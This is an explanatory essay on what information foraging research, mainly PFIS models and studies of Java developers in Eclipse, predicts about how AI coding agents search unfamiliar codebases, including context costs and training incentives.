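# What information foraging research predicts about how AI agents search unfamiliar codebases

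## What is information foraging, and how does a coding agent search?

Information foraging theory uses the way animals look for food to explain how people look for information. An animal follows signs of prey, feeds in one place while food is plentiful, and then moves on. A person with a question searches web pages or filing cabinets in much the same way. Two researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto developed the theory in the 1990s. Since the 2000s, software researchers have used it to predict where programmers go in an unfamiliar codebase, the full set of source files behind a program.

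A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) that works on software in a loop, calling tools to search, read, run and edit code. Given a bug report and a program of several thousand files, it has to find the few files that matter before it can fix anything. That looks like a foraging problem. But nobody seems to have tested information foraging theory directly on coding agents, so predictions about them have to draw on studies of people and then be checked against what researchers have measured in agents.

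### From food to information

Biologists and anthropologists use optimal foraging theory to ask which feeding habits would serve an animal best, given where its food lies and what the food costs to get. They assume that evolution favours animals that take in energy quickly. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, kept the mathematics and changed the currency. They started from a formula that ecologists call Holling's disc equation:

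R = U / (Ts + Th)

U is the net gain, Ts is the time spent searching, Th is the time spent handling what the search turned up, and R is the resulting rate of gain. The gain is energy for a wolf and, for a person, information that helps with the task at hand.

Pirolli and Card also likened ordinary information retrieval to a wolf hunting prey. A spider that builds a web and waits is more like someone who sets up a filter to catch incoming news. Human hunters band together when food is unpredictable, accepting a smaller average catch to lower the risk of going days without any. Pirolli and Card had watched professional market analysts pass references to one another for a similar reason, so that nobody missed an important document.

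They attached two conditions to the theory. First, information has value only for a particular task, so a file about currency formatting may help a great deal with one bug and be useless for the next. Second, the theory describes what a well-adapted searcher would do with limited time and incomplete knowledge. It doesn't require people to calculate perfectly, and real people often settle for good enough. The second condition is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a searcher who seems to do badly may have been doing well under some limit that nobody measured.

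### The vocabulary, in code

Suppose an online shop receives a bug report that invoice emails show the wrong currency for Swiss customers, and a programmer who has never seen the shop's code tries to fix it. Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues (2013), in *How Programmers Debug, Revisited*, adapted the theory's terms to this kind of situation.

The *predator* is the programmer. The *prey* is whatever the programmer needs to know to fix the bug, including things learned on the way, such as how the shop stores a customer's country. For their measurements, Lawrance and colleagues narrowed the prey to the places in the code that must change.

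A *patch* is a place where information is grouped together, such as the file `billing/currency.py` or the `billing` folder around it. Henley (2021), in *A theory of how developers seek information*, also counts program output and the debugger's display as patches. The scale of a patch depends on what one wants to explain. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, makes the same point about the web, where a patch can be a page or a whole site. Programmers also call an edit to a program a patch, so from here on "patch" means a place to forage, and "code change" means an edit that an agent or developer makes to fix something.

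A *cue* is something visible that hints at what lies behind a link or in a file, such as the name `currency.py` or a comment reading "Swiss francs need special rounding". Lawrance and colleagues give the example of a line of Java, `System.out.println(someData);`. In many code editors, programmers can click on `println` to jump to the code that defines it. The words "system", "out", "println" and "someData" are the cues to what they will find there.

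*Information scent* is the searcher's estimate, drawn from cues, of how likely a path is to lead to the prey and how much effort it will take. Lawrance and colleagues insist that scent exists only in the programmer's head, while the cue is on the screen. Two people can therefore get different scents from the same cue. A file named `chf_rules.py` strongly suggests the bug to anyone who knows that CHF is the code for the Swiss franc, and suggests nothing to anyone who doesn't. To measure scent, researchers compute a proxy from the similarity of words. The idea predates its use on code. *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997) studied people using a document browser that often had only four lines of text to represent 100,000 documents, and those lines were the users' only cues. *SNIF-ACT* (Fu and Pirolli, 2007) gives the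 example of a person looking for medical treatments for cancer who finds a web link with the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". The link looks promising even though it contains neither "cancer" nor "treatment", because the reader has seen its words used with those two before.

*Topology* means the paths a searcher can take, such as clicking from `println` to its definition or opening a file from a folder listing. Two pieces of code that depend on each other may still be far apart for the searcher if no link joins them.

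*Enrichment*, finally, is changing the surroundings to make later searching more productive. Bryant distinguishes enrichment that shortens the trip between patches, as a bookmark does, from enrichment that improves the yield within a patch, as a more precise search query does. A text search of the shop's code for "currency" is a good example because it gathers matching lines from six files into a single list, which is a new patch.

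In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) combined most of this into a full theory, with separate models for how long to stay in a patch, how to judge scent, and which kinds of item to pursue.

### Value per cost

Kwan, Fleming and Piorkowski (2012), in *Information Foraging Theory for Collaborative Software Development*, describe a forager who can always read more of the current patch, follow a link to another patch, or enrich the surroundings. The theory's central proposition is that the forager chooses among these options to try to get the most value per unit of cost. The forager can't know a file's true value or cost before opening it, so the choice depends on expectations, which are based in large part on cues. Henley writes the ideal choice as the largest V/C and the choice people actually make as the largest E(V)/E(C), where V is value, C is cost and E means "expected".

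In the Swiss invoices example, suppose finding the fault is worth 100 points and the programmer has so far looked only at file names and sizes. All the numbers here are invented.

| Option | Chance of finding the fault | Expected value | Expected cost | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `billing/currency.py` (120 lines) | 30% | 30 | 2 minutes | 15 |
| Read all of `core/orders.py` (2,400 lines) | 60% | 60 | 20 minutes | 3 |

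Although the fault is twice as likely to be in `core/orders.py`, the programmer should open `billing/currency.py` first because it is so quick to check. Enrichment can reverse that order without changing the code or the location of the fault. Searching `core/orders.py` for the word "currency" and reading only around the matches might take two and a half minutes. This could miss the fault, so suppose the chance of finding it drops to 50%. That gives 50 points for 2.5 minutes, or 20 a minute, which makes `core/orders.py` the better file to check first.

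The programmer may then find that `billing/currency.py` contains only a list of currency symbols. Opening the file was reasonable, but the cue was misleading. *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally* (Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues, 2016) found that over half of professional developers' navigation choices produced less value than the developers had predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort than predicted. So a wasted visit is weak evidence against the proposition. A stronger test would need to measure what the searcher expected beforehand.

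A searcher can use the same reasoning to decide what to ignore. Bryant retells an example of Pirolli's in which a woman runs a business by email. Each order earns her $10. One junk message in a hundred saves her $10, so a junk message is worth ten cents on average, and every message takes a minute to read. If she gets an order every four hours, she earns about four cents a minute by attending only to orders, so the junk is worth reading. If she gets an order every hour, she earns about sixteen cents a minute that way, so she should delete the junk unread, however much of it arrives. Whether an agent should open a vaguely named `helpers.py` likewise depends on how useful its alternatives are. Under a related result, the marginal value theorem, a searcher should leave a patch when the current rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole environment.

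### The agent's loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, the harness, assembles a long text with general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the name of the current folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model, often after some reasoning, produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model's first request is a command that prints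 that file.

For the Swiss invoices, the agent might begin by listing the top folder and getting back `billing`, `core` and `tests`. It then searches all files for "currency" and gets the matching lines with their file names. It reads lines 300 to 380 of `core/orders.py`, makes an edit, and runs the shop's tests to see whether anything broke. The model reads and edits files only through tools, and it sees only the text they return.

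Nearly all coding agents have these tools. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they had from 0 to 37 tools. Every agent that lets the model choose its own actions could read, search, edit and execute code. Seven of the 13 use the plain cycle of thought, tool call and result as their main control structure. Aider, the agent with no tools, leaves the choice of files to the user, so the user does the foraging.

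A search tool's output determines which cues the model gets. *RepoNav* (2026) contrasts two common designs. Command-line tools expose the raw files and leave the agent to infer the structure from command output, while snippet search returns a flat list of code fragments. *FastCode* (2026) describes a third design, which returns only file paths and match counts so that the agent can judge a file before reading it. Paths alone can reveal a good deal about a file. Anthropic's engineers point out that a file named `test_utils.py` suggests one purpose in a `tests` folder and another in `src/core_logic`. Such a path is a cue in the theory's sense, but the engineers' remark does not establish how far agents follow these cues.

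### Why reading is expensive for an agent

The agent's *context* is the text the model receives at a given step, including everything it has read so far in the run. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. Bolin explains that Codex keeps each request self-contained, so it resends the whole history at every step.

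This means that an agent, unlike a person, processes a file again at every step after reading it. If `core/orders.py` is 24,000 tokens long and an agent reads all of it at step 5 of a 50-step run, the file is part of the input for the remaining 45 steps, which adds up to 1,080,000 tokens. If the agent read it at step 45 instead, the total would be 120,000. The amount of text sent over a run grows with the square of the number of steps. Rombaut cites Fan and colleagues, who measured the growth in input from call to call and named it the "token snowball effect".

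Providers reduce this with caching, which stores the computation for the unchanged beginning of the text and reuses it. When caching works, Bolin writes, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the conversation's length instead of its square. But the old text still takes up room in the context window, and the model has to pick out what matters from it. Anthropic's engineers report that models recall information less accurately as the context fills up, and they advise treating context as a finite resource.

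When the context window is nearly full, many agents compact it by replacing the history with a summary. Anthropic's Claude Code keeps the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. By the time the agent writes its code change, the context may therefore contain only a phrase about a file it read early in the run.

Coding agents read a lot of code that never shows up in their answer or code change, and they process it again at every later step. This is puzzling, because a forager that maximised value per unit of effort should be more selective, unless the reading helps in a way the final edit does not show. For example, ruling out a possible cause of a bug is useful but changes no code.

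An overseer, the person or model that reviews an agent's work to judge whether to trust it, has to settle such questions from the *trajectory*, the record of the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. This record can have gaps. In Codex, for example, the harness stores reasoning between steps as a short summary and an encrypted block. Suppose the trajectory shows that the agent opened `core/orders.py` at step 5 and edited `billing/currency.py` at step 30. The tool calls would look the same whether the agent ruled out the first file and moved on or would have made the same edit without ever opening it.

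## How do developers search code they do not know?

Like an agent, a programmer who fixes a fault in unfamiliar code leaves a record of searches and opened files, most of them with no visible connection to the few lines that change at the end. With people, though, researchers can have them talk while they work, or play the screen recording back to them and ask why each file looked worth opening. A few studies did this from 2006 onwards, mostly with Java programs and the Eclipse editor.

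### Seeking, relating and collecting

Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006), in *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, gave developers a small drawing program called Paint and 70 minutes to work through three fault reports and two feature requests from imaginary users. Paint had nine source files and 503 lines of code, with no comments or documentation. The developers earned $10 for each request they completed. About every three minutes, the researchers interrupted them with a multiplication problem to simulate a colleague's question. The researchers recruited 31 people and analysed the sessions of the ten with the most Java experience. All ten were students, though seven called themselves Java experts. Two of the researchers stepped through the recordings together and logged 2,870 actions.

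Developers usually started a task by guessing a relevant name and searching the text for it. They did this in 40 of 48 cases and browsed the list of files in the other eight. Their guesses were sensible but often wrong. For one fault, eight of the nine developers who attempted it resized the window, noticed that the canvas was only partly painted, and searched for "paint". This search always led them to `paintComponent()`, which did not cause the fault. For another, half the developers first inspected a file called `PencilPaint`, but the code they needed was in the more generically named `PaintWindow`.

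On average, 88% of a developer's searches led to nothing the developer used later in the task. Ko and colleagues give this figure while discussing the three faults, so it may not apply to the two feature requests. They attribute the 25 minutes that the average developer spent inspecting irrelevant code at least partly to these failed searches.

Once developers found something useful, they followed connections from it to related code, for example from a variable to the code that computes its value. Each developer followed about 65 such connections. They often returned to code they had just left, in 27% of moves along direct connections and 34% of moves along indirect ones. Some returned to compare two pieces of code, and others to edit several pieces that had to be consistent.

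Developers also had to keep track of what they had found. They mostly did this by leaving files open in tabs, scrolled to the right position, which is a fragile form of enrichment. Five developers set a hard task aside to do an easier one and closed some tabs to make room. When they returned to the hard task, they needed about a minute on average to find their place again.

Ko and colleagues describe program understanding as a cycle of seeking, relating and collecting information. In the paper's best-known result, developers spent 35% of their working time on the mechanics of navigation, which included scrolling, stepping through search results and finding the way back, largely between pieces of code that did matter. Later papers sometimes misquote this figure as time spent reading or exploring code. A better editor could remove much of this navigation time. The 25 minutes spent on irrelevant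 code are a separate count, and a better editor would reduce them only if it gave better cues.

### Scent and hypotheses

Older theories of debugging held that programmers form a hypothesis and read code to test it. For example, a programmer who suspects that the program mishandles dates reads the date code. Under these theories, predicting which file a programmer will open next requires knowing the hypothesis. Lawrance and colleagues thought that the cues on the screen might be enough to predict it.

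The researchers recruited 12 professional programmers at IBM and analysed data from ten, excluding one pilot session and one damaged recording. The programmers worked on RSSOwl, a news feed reader with 80,520 lines of Java in 193 files. None of them knew the code. Each spent up to an hour on each of two real issues that the project's developers had not yet resolved. One was a bug that garbled certain special characters in headlines, and the other was a request for a missing feature to remove old news items by age. The researchers chose issues too hard to finish in an hour because they were more interested in how the programmers searched than in the fix.

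The programmers thought aloud as they worked. The researchers counted a remark as a hypothesis if it was explicitly about where the fault lay or how to fix it. They counted it as scent if the programmer named something to look for, or said that a trail had become promising or unpromising. On average, the programmers made 4.14 times as many remarks about scent as about hypotheses, and every programmer made more remarks about scent on both issues.

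Programmers started few hypotheses, sometimes only one or two per issue, revised them many times, and abandoned half of them. They were also easily diverted. One programmer came across a class called "entity resolver", said they had no idea what it was, and went to find out without stating any hypothesis about the bug. The researchers examined two programmers' sessions more closely and found scent-following in every kind of activity, from getting an overview of the code to checking the result. But most of these two programmers' remarks about hypotheses, 76 of 101, came while they were working out the fix.

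The four-to-one ratio depends on how the researchers distinguished scent from hypotheses. They counted "So is it something in this directory?" as scent, but it could pass for a small hypothesis. Lawrance and colleagues acknowledge that some remarks they didn't code as hypotheses may have been related to one, and that people may find it easier to talk about a name on the screen than about a half-formed suspicion. The count shows that a great deal of searching goes on without an explicit hypothesis, though it doesn't show that programmers rarely have one. This finding gave the researchers a reason to try predicting navigation from cues alone.

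### How PFIS makes a prediction

Their model, PFIS (Programmer Flow by Information Scent), is a program that estimates where a programmer will go, given a bug report, the source code and a starting place. In Java, a *method* is a named block of code that does one job, and a *class* is a group of methods, usually in its own file. PFIS follows links between methods and classes, such as the link from a line that uses a method to the method's definition.

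1. *Split names into words.* `getSafeXMLFeedURL` becomes "get", "safe", "xml", "feed" and "url". PFIS reduces words to their stems and discards common English words and Java's own keywords.
2. *Weight the words.* PFIS uses a standard formula called tf-idf: weight = f × log(N/n). Here f is how often the word occurs in a text, divided by the count for that text's most frequent word. N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. In a news reader, the word "news" turns up nearly everywhere and gets a weight near zero.
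3. *Compare each link with the bug report.* PFIS treats the words around a link as a short text and takes its cosine similarity with the report. To do this it multiplies the weights of each shared word, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists of weights (the length is the square root of the sum of the squares). The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions.
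4. *Spread activation along the links.* PFIS imagines a crowd of programmers at the starting place and divides them among the links in proportion to the similarities. It then does the same from each place they reach.

The last step has a compact formula:

A(t) = α × PS × A(t−1) + E

A(t) lists how much of the crowd is at each place after t rounds, PS holds the share that each link receives, and E marks the starting place. α shrinks the crowd each round to account for people who stop following links.

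The Swiss invoices are a small example. Suppose the bug report reads "Invoice email shows wrong currency", the programmer starts in a method called `sendInvoice`, and the code has only four links.

| Link | Words around it | Similarity to the report | Share of those leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sendInvoice` to `formatTotal` | format, total, invoice, currency | 0.46 | 58% |
| `sendInvoice` to `openConnection` | open, connection, email, server | 0.33 | 42% |
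| `formatTotal` to `currencyFor` | currency, country | 0.15 | 100% |
| `formatTotal` to `roundUp` | round, cent | 0 | 0% |

"Currency" occurs near two of the four links, so its weight is log₂(4/2) = 1. Every other word near a link occurs near only one, so its weight is log₂(4/1) = 2. "Shows" and "wrong" occur near no link, so the report's list is "invoice" (2), "email" (2) and "currency" (1), and its length is √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3. The first link's list also contains "invoice" and "currency", so the products of the matching weights add up to 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. That link's list has length √13, or about 3.61, and dividing 5 by the product of the two lengths gives 5 / (3 × 3.61) = 0.46.

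If the whole crowd starts at `sendInvoice` and α is 0.85, the value used in later versions of the model, then after one round `formatTotal` has 0.85 × 0.58 = 0.49 and `openConnection` has 0.36. After two rounds, `currencyFor` has 0.85 × 0.49 = 0.42. It now scores higher than `openConnection`, even though it is two clicks away and its own link matches the report less well, because it is reached through `formatTotal`, which has the stronger link from `sendInvoice`. Plain text similarity would ignore the links and compare the report with the full text of each method. If `currencyFor` consists mostly of country codes, that comparison could rank it near the bottom.

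### What predicted the next move

Before testing PFIS, Lawrance and colleagues asked which description of a programmer's aim best predicts where the programmer goes next. They tried three: what the programmer had just said about what to look for, the hypothesis the programmer had just stated, and the bug report. For each one, they ranked places in the code by simple text similarity to the description and checked how high the programmer's actual next destination came. The bug report worked best, placing that destination about 50 places higher on average than either kind of spoken aim did.

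The finding shows how little of a person's purpose gets into their literal words. Programmers may know what they are looking for even when their words don't reveal it. The test used a program that matches words, and people thinking aloud say things like "Where is that?" The program also can't distinguish one programmer's "getTitle?", which meant that the search was still on, from "getTitle!", which meant that it was over. Programmers also leave many of their aims unspoken. A listener who could see the screen might have predicted much better, but the finding is still a warning for anyone who plans to review an agent's work by its stated reasons.

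The researchers then gave the bug report to both PFIS and plain text similarity. On the broken feature, PFIS ranked the true destination about 22 places higher on average than text similarity did. At one setting, with 1,000 places to choose from, its top 200 would include the right one about 90% of the time. That is far better than chance, but the list is too long to be practical to read. On the missing feature, PFIS ranked the true destination about 15 places lower than text similarity did.

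Lawrance and colleagues suspect that faults and feature requests differ in character, but they studied only one of each. A possible reason for the difference comes from Ko's study, in which developers who had to add a line-thickness slider to Paint often began by looking for existing sliders to copy. Someone looking for a model to copy may jump straight to a similar feature elsewhere in the program, so the links from their current place in the code matter less. A fault's symptom and cause are more likely to be connected by such links.

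An earlier test of PFIS had been more favourable. In *Using information scent to model the dynamic foraging behavior of programmers*, Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues found that its predictions came close to a group of programmers' pooled decisions about where to navigate, and were significantly better than individual programmers' decisions. This didn't show whether the programmers were going to the right places, since a misleading name can attract many of them. *Can information foraging pick the fix?*, also by Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues, therefore compared over 200 bug reports and feature requests from an open-source project with the files that its developers eventually changed. Word overlap between the issue and the code narrowed down the right files quite well. The words of a report therefore help locate the fix, whatever route a programmer takes.

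The most awkward result for PFIS came from some of the same researchers. In *Modeling Programmer Navigation*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2011) compared eight simple predictors on one student's navigation while fixing one bug in each of two unfamiliar programs. A prediction counted as correct if the student's next method was among the predictor's top ten. When they counted only moves made by clicking, similarity to the bug report predicted 4% of moves, while a rule favouring recently visited methods predicted 54%. When they also counted methods that came into view through scrolling, similarity to the bug report predicted 7%, while a rule favouring nearby methods in the same file predicted 87%.

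| Predictor | Hits among 123 clicks | Hits among 676 changes of view |
|---|---|---|
| Recently visited methods | 54% | 45% |
| Nearby methods in the same file | 27% | 87% |
| Similarity to the bug report | 4% | 7% |

Piorkowski and colleagues could not explain why the bug report was such a poor predictor, but suggested that its wording might matter. They also predicted individual methods, while Lawrance's team predicted files. A bug report may well help identify the right file without indicating the order in which someone reads its methods. Data from one student is also very limited evidence.

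Even so, most of the student's moves were to the next method up or down the page, or back to something familiar. Information foraging theory can accommodate this, because a neighbouring method takes almost no effort to read and even a faint scent can justify a glance. But effort may then explain as much of the movement as scent does. A combined model, PFIS3, which updates PFIS with a bonus for recently visited methods, predicted the next click correctly with its top guess 20% of the time, while none of the simple predictors managed more than about 4%. *An empirical evaluation of models of programmer navigation* partly repeated the comparison with ten participants, and found that navigation measured by clicks agreed closely with what human observers reported.

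### Changing aims

PFIS works from a bug report that stays the same throughout the task, but a programmer's goal can change within minutes. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals* (2010) introduced PFIS2, which allows for such changes. Its developers tested it on seven months of programmers' everyday navigation, where there was often no single task to base predictions on, and reported that it did remarkably well. Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues later built a tool that used the theory to recommend places in the code to visit (*Reactive Information Foraging*, 2012). They inferred from the recommendations programmers found useful that goals change rapidly and often during debugging.

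Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2013) studied nine professional developers to find out what those goals are, in *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets*. A programmer's "diet" is the kinds of information they look for. The developers spent half their time foraging, and they used enrichment more than the researchers had expected. Fifty-eight percent of their foraging fell into recognisable patterns, most of which earlier research had not described. *Recording and Interpreting Developer Behaviour in Programming Tasks* (2024) describes two patterns from Piorkowski's work. In "Oscillate", a developer moves back and forth between two neighbouring stages of understanding. In "Restart", a developer reaches the most advanced stage and then begins again from the lowest. A record of either pattern would look repetitive, and an observer could easily mistake it for aimless searching.

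In *To Fix or to Learn?* (2015), Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues tested whether developers' purpose changes how they search. They gave 11 students the same bug in jEdit, a text editor with 98,652 lines of code. Six had to fix the bug, and the other five had to learn enough to help a new colleague fix it. The students worked for half an hour, and then the researchers played back each student's recording and asked about each choice the student had made.

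The two groups described broadly similar goals, with no statistically significant difference between them, but they searched differently. Students who had to fix the bug based many of their choices on stack traces, which list the exact lines a program was executing when it failed. Students who had to learn relied more on the file tree and search results, which both show how the program is organised. One student in the fixing group wanted "to do as little of that really high level architectural stuff" as possible. About 45% of the cues that learners attended to came from what they had seen the running program do, compared with 28% for fixers.

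Learners seemed to do better when they kept changing the kind of cue they followed. They reported success in 4 of 9 cases where they switched, and in 1 of 17 where they stuck with the same kind. The difference was statistically significant, but two of the five learners account for all four successes. The evidence that the assignment affected where students looked is stronger, with 81 decisions to compare. This effect also makes it harder to call a search wasteful, because browsing the file tree may help someone prepare another person to fix a bug even if it is a poor way to fix the bug oneself.

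*PFIS-V* (Srinivasa Ragavan, Pandya and colleagues, 2017) addresses the fact that code often exists in many similar versions. Seven novice programmers had 50 minutes to restore some old features of a browser game, with over 700 earlier versions available to copy from. PFIS-V adds links between matching methods in different versions, and assumes that a programmer who has seen one version of a method expects the next to be the same. Across more than 650 recorded navigations, it improved on PFIS3's accuracy by about 10% on average. Five of the seven programmers chose among versions by looking at dates, change logs or the running game. The model could not account for these choices because it uses only the words and links in source code.

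### How far the findings reach

Apart from the field studies, each of these investigations analysed only one to 11 people, most of them students, because transcribing an hour of recorded work takes several hours. Margaret Burnett of Oregon State University is an author of almost all the later studies, so they are not fully independent evidence. In *Information Foraging as a Foundation for Code Navigation* (2011), Niu, Mahmoud and Bradshaw at Mississippi State University also found that foraging ideas gave useful insight into how developers navigate code, but they called their study preliminary.

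Most of the evidence also comes from one programming language and one editor, Eclipse. The editor matters because it affects which moves are easy. Eclipse lets programmers click from the use of a method to its definition, but few of those in the RSSOwl study used its search successfully, and it listed results alphabetically by class rather than by relevance. PFIS leaves out text search altogether. People who mainly used a good search tool might take quite different routes through the same code. The browser-game study offers some reassurance because it used another language and editor, though it gave its programmers an unusual task.

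The models' greatest weakness is how they measure scent. Researchers can't observe a programmer's expectations directly, so PFIS uses the overlap between words as a proxy. When it predicts badly, the theory may be wrong, or the programmer may have followed a cue that word overlap doesn't capture. The students working on jEdit often described such cues. They skipped a method because it seemed too specific, or chose a result because it was listed first. People can also connect "beam" and "dose" with cancer treatment, which tf-idf can't do. The models therefore test a narrow version of the theory, and their failures are weaker evidence against the broad version than they seem.

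Studies give reasonable support to the broad version of information foraging theory, which is that people in unfamiliar code navigate by names and other visible hints, prefer moves that take little effort, and change course when they find something more promising. They give much weaker support to the claim that people choose the *best* value for their effort, because testing that would require measuring what each alternative was worth.

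### How much fruitless reading is normal?

These studies allow a rough estimate of how often competent people look in the wrong place, although they count different things.

Ko's figure of 88% is the highest, and it is a share of searches. It is based only on whether a search led to something of later use, so it probably counts a search that ruled out suspect code as a failure. The team's figure for time is lower, with developers spending 25 minutes of a 70-minute session, or about 36%, on irrelevant code. That percentage should be corrected for interruptions, which took up 22% of the developers' time and left about 55 minutes for work. Irrelevant code took about 46% of that working time.

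In their comparison of fixing and learning, Piorkowski and colleagues tabulated 61 choices by the tactic behind them. Students said they had met their goal after only 11 of these choices (18%). This is a minimum, because students who found the answer but did not say so were not counted as successes.

Piorkowski and colleagues found that over half of professional developers' navigation choices yielded less than the developers had predicted. By this measure, a file that proved useful, but less useful than hoped, would count as a disappointment. Even a developer whose predictions were right on average could be disappointed about half the time. The finding shows that people are poor at judging a single move in advance, not that half of all moves are worthless.

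It is reasonable to assume that when competent programmers work in unfamiliar code, most of their searches fail to find what they need, and they spend a third to a half of their time on code that turns out to be irrelevant. The time range comes from ten students working on a 503-line program. Larger programs give developers more irrelevant code to explore, while comments and better names would help them avoid some of it, so the true figure for ordinary work could lie well outside that range. Programmers do seem able to read a lot of irrelevant code and still do the job. The same ten students completed an average of 3.4 of their five tasks, and almost all of them finished the three easier ones.

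The share of code that people read and never edit must be higher still, because some code is useful to read even when it doesn't need changing. Ko and colleagues saw developers study code to copy its design, to learn what a neighbouring piece of code was for, or to find out what a setting meant. For the thickness slider, the smallest adequate solution involved 12 lines, but developers treated an average of 33 lines as relevant. An overseer who counted only the edited lines as useful would have dismissed much of the reading that made the edit possible.

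## Why might a theory of human search apply to an AI agent?

PFIS predicts a programmer's next move without information about what the programmer is thinking. Lawrance and colleagues did not need this information because foraging theory is a form of *rational analysis*, a method from cognitive psychology that predicts a person's behaviour by working out what would serve them best. Foraging theory applies to coding agents only if that method also works for trained models.

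### Predicting behaviour from the outside

In *Is human cognition adaptive?*, Anderson (1991) proposed that researchers could predict what people do by assuming that people respond to their surroundings in the best possible way. The researcher specifies a person's goal, where useful things tend to be in the environment, how much time and effort each action takes, and a few limits on memory or attention. The researcher then predicts that the person will do whatever works best under those conditions. If people do something else, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. In Anderson's account of problem solving, people weigh the chance of reaching a goal against the time and effort of searching for a solution, whether they search in their heads or in the world.

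The method works only if the searcher is adapted, meaning that something has shaped its behaviour to be at least close to the best. A program that opened files at random would face the same bug report and the same demands on time and effort as a programmer, but knowing the best move would not help anyone predict what it did next.

Evolution is the usual explanation for why people search as the theory predicts. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour, 2024) describes the theory's assumption that people look for information using habits that evolved for finding food. That assumption is hard to check, and critics of rational analysis have long complained that a theorist can invent whatever ancestral environment fits the data. Practice is a less speculative explanation, since someone who has opened thousands of source files has had many chances to learn which names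 are worth following.

*Information Farming* (2026) quotes Pirolli and Card as expecting "adaptive systems" in general, not only people, to evolve towards states that "maximize gains of valuable information per unit cost". A language model adapts to its training, so it could be such a system, depending on whether its training favours finding valuable information, using few resources, or both.

### What could adapt a model

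Researchers already explain some model behaviour in this way. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) proposes a "teleological" approach, which predicts how a model will behave from the problem it was trained to solve. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) likens the study of a model's training data to rational analysis, with the data as the model's environment. Such explanations should in principle be easier to test for models than for people, because a developer can inspect the training data, while nobody can inspect the environment in which humans evolved. However, developers often keep the data private, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

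A model's early training consists mostly of predicting text and code that people wrote. This should teach it a lot about the cues that names provide, because in most programs a file called `currency.py` deals with currency. It should teach the model much less about searching, because a code repository records the finished program and its past changes, but not which files programmers opened, skimmed and closed while working.

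Developers can also train a model to imitate recorded runs of other agents, which passes on any habits in those runs, including long searches. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to a reward. *PatchScout* (West and Dragut, 2026) points out that researchers have used both methods to teach models when to search for documents.

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning to gather apples in a simple simulation came close to following the marginal value theorem, which gives the best time to leave a patch, but tended to stay too long. A likely reason is that the theorem assumes a forager who knows the whole environment, while these agents saw only part of it.

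Language models show hints of foraging even without such training. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language models controlled agents that gathered energy in a grid world. The agents made long moves more often than a random walker would, a pattern resembling that of animals, which search intensively near food and travel further when they find none. But a random walker is a weak baseline, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of foraging. Performance also depended heavily on presentation, with the agents collecting two to three times as much energy when they received their surroundings as coordinates instead of a map drawn in text characters.

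### Rewarding success without charging for effort

A serious objection to applying the theory to coding agents is that rewarding only success in training gives an agent no reason to search efficiently. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out a philosophical account in which an outcome of some behaviour counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to reinforce the behaviour in the past. By this standard, wasting energy is a failure for a wolf because wolves that wasted energy left fewer cubs. But if a coding agent's reward depends only on whether its code change passes the tests, a fix found after reading ten files gets the same reward as one found after reading a hundred.

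Suppose each file that an agent opens has a 30% chance of revealing the fault in the Swiss invoices, provided that the earlier files did not reveal it. The *n*th file then raises the chance of success by

0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹

If reading a file costs 2% of what a fix is worth, the agent should read eight files, because the eighth adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a fix and the ninth adds only 1.7. If reading is free, the agent should still read the fiftieth file, which adds less than a millionth of a percentage point. Which file it reads first also makes no difference, so the agent could understand every cue perfectly and still ignore them all.

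One reply is that limits create costs even when the reward does not mention them. Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, write the goal of a search as

Σ w(t) × r(t)

Here r(t) is the reward from the document examined at step t, and w(t) is the weight given to rewards at that step. With a fixed budget of J documents, w(t) is 1 up to step J and 0 afterwards. Every useless document then takes the place of one that might have helped, so the searcher should start with the most promising. A coding agent has similar limits in its context window and, often, in the number of steps it may take, but these matter only when they are tight. An agent could read all 503 lines of Ko's Paint program without coming near its context limit, so that limit gives it no reason to be selective there.

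Models recall information less accurately from a crowded context, so training that rewards only success may also discourage an agent from reading too much. This pressure should weaken as models get better at handling long contexts.

Finally, people can discourage long searches, either in training or in their instructions. Zhuo and Liu (2026) tested such instructions in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*. They gave four models the same tools for reading code and asked them to explain aspects of six real codebases, such as how a feature worked or where the risks lay. In some runs, they told the agent it had a budget of 12 turns and reminded it during the run to wrap up. All four models took fewer turns and read fewer files and lines than they did without a budget. Three also wrote more reasoning per turn and took longer over each turn, though slow servers could account for some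 of the extra time.

So agents can economise when asked. That isn't enough to show that the theory applies to them, because it predicts that foragers weigh the effort of searching without being reminded. Together, these replies give good reason to expect an agent to search selectively when its limits are tight, when clutter confuses it, or when its developers penalised length in training. In other cases the objection holds, and an agent may search far longer than the theory predicts.

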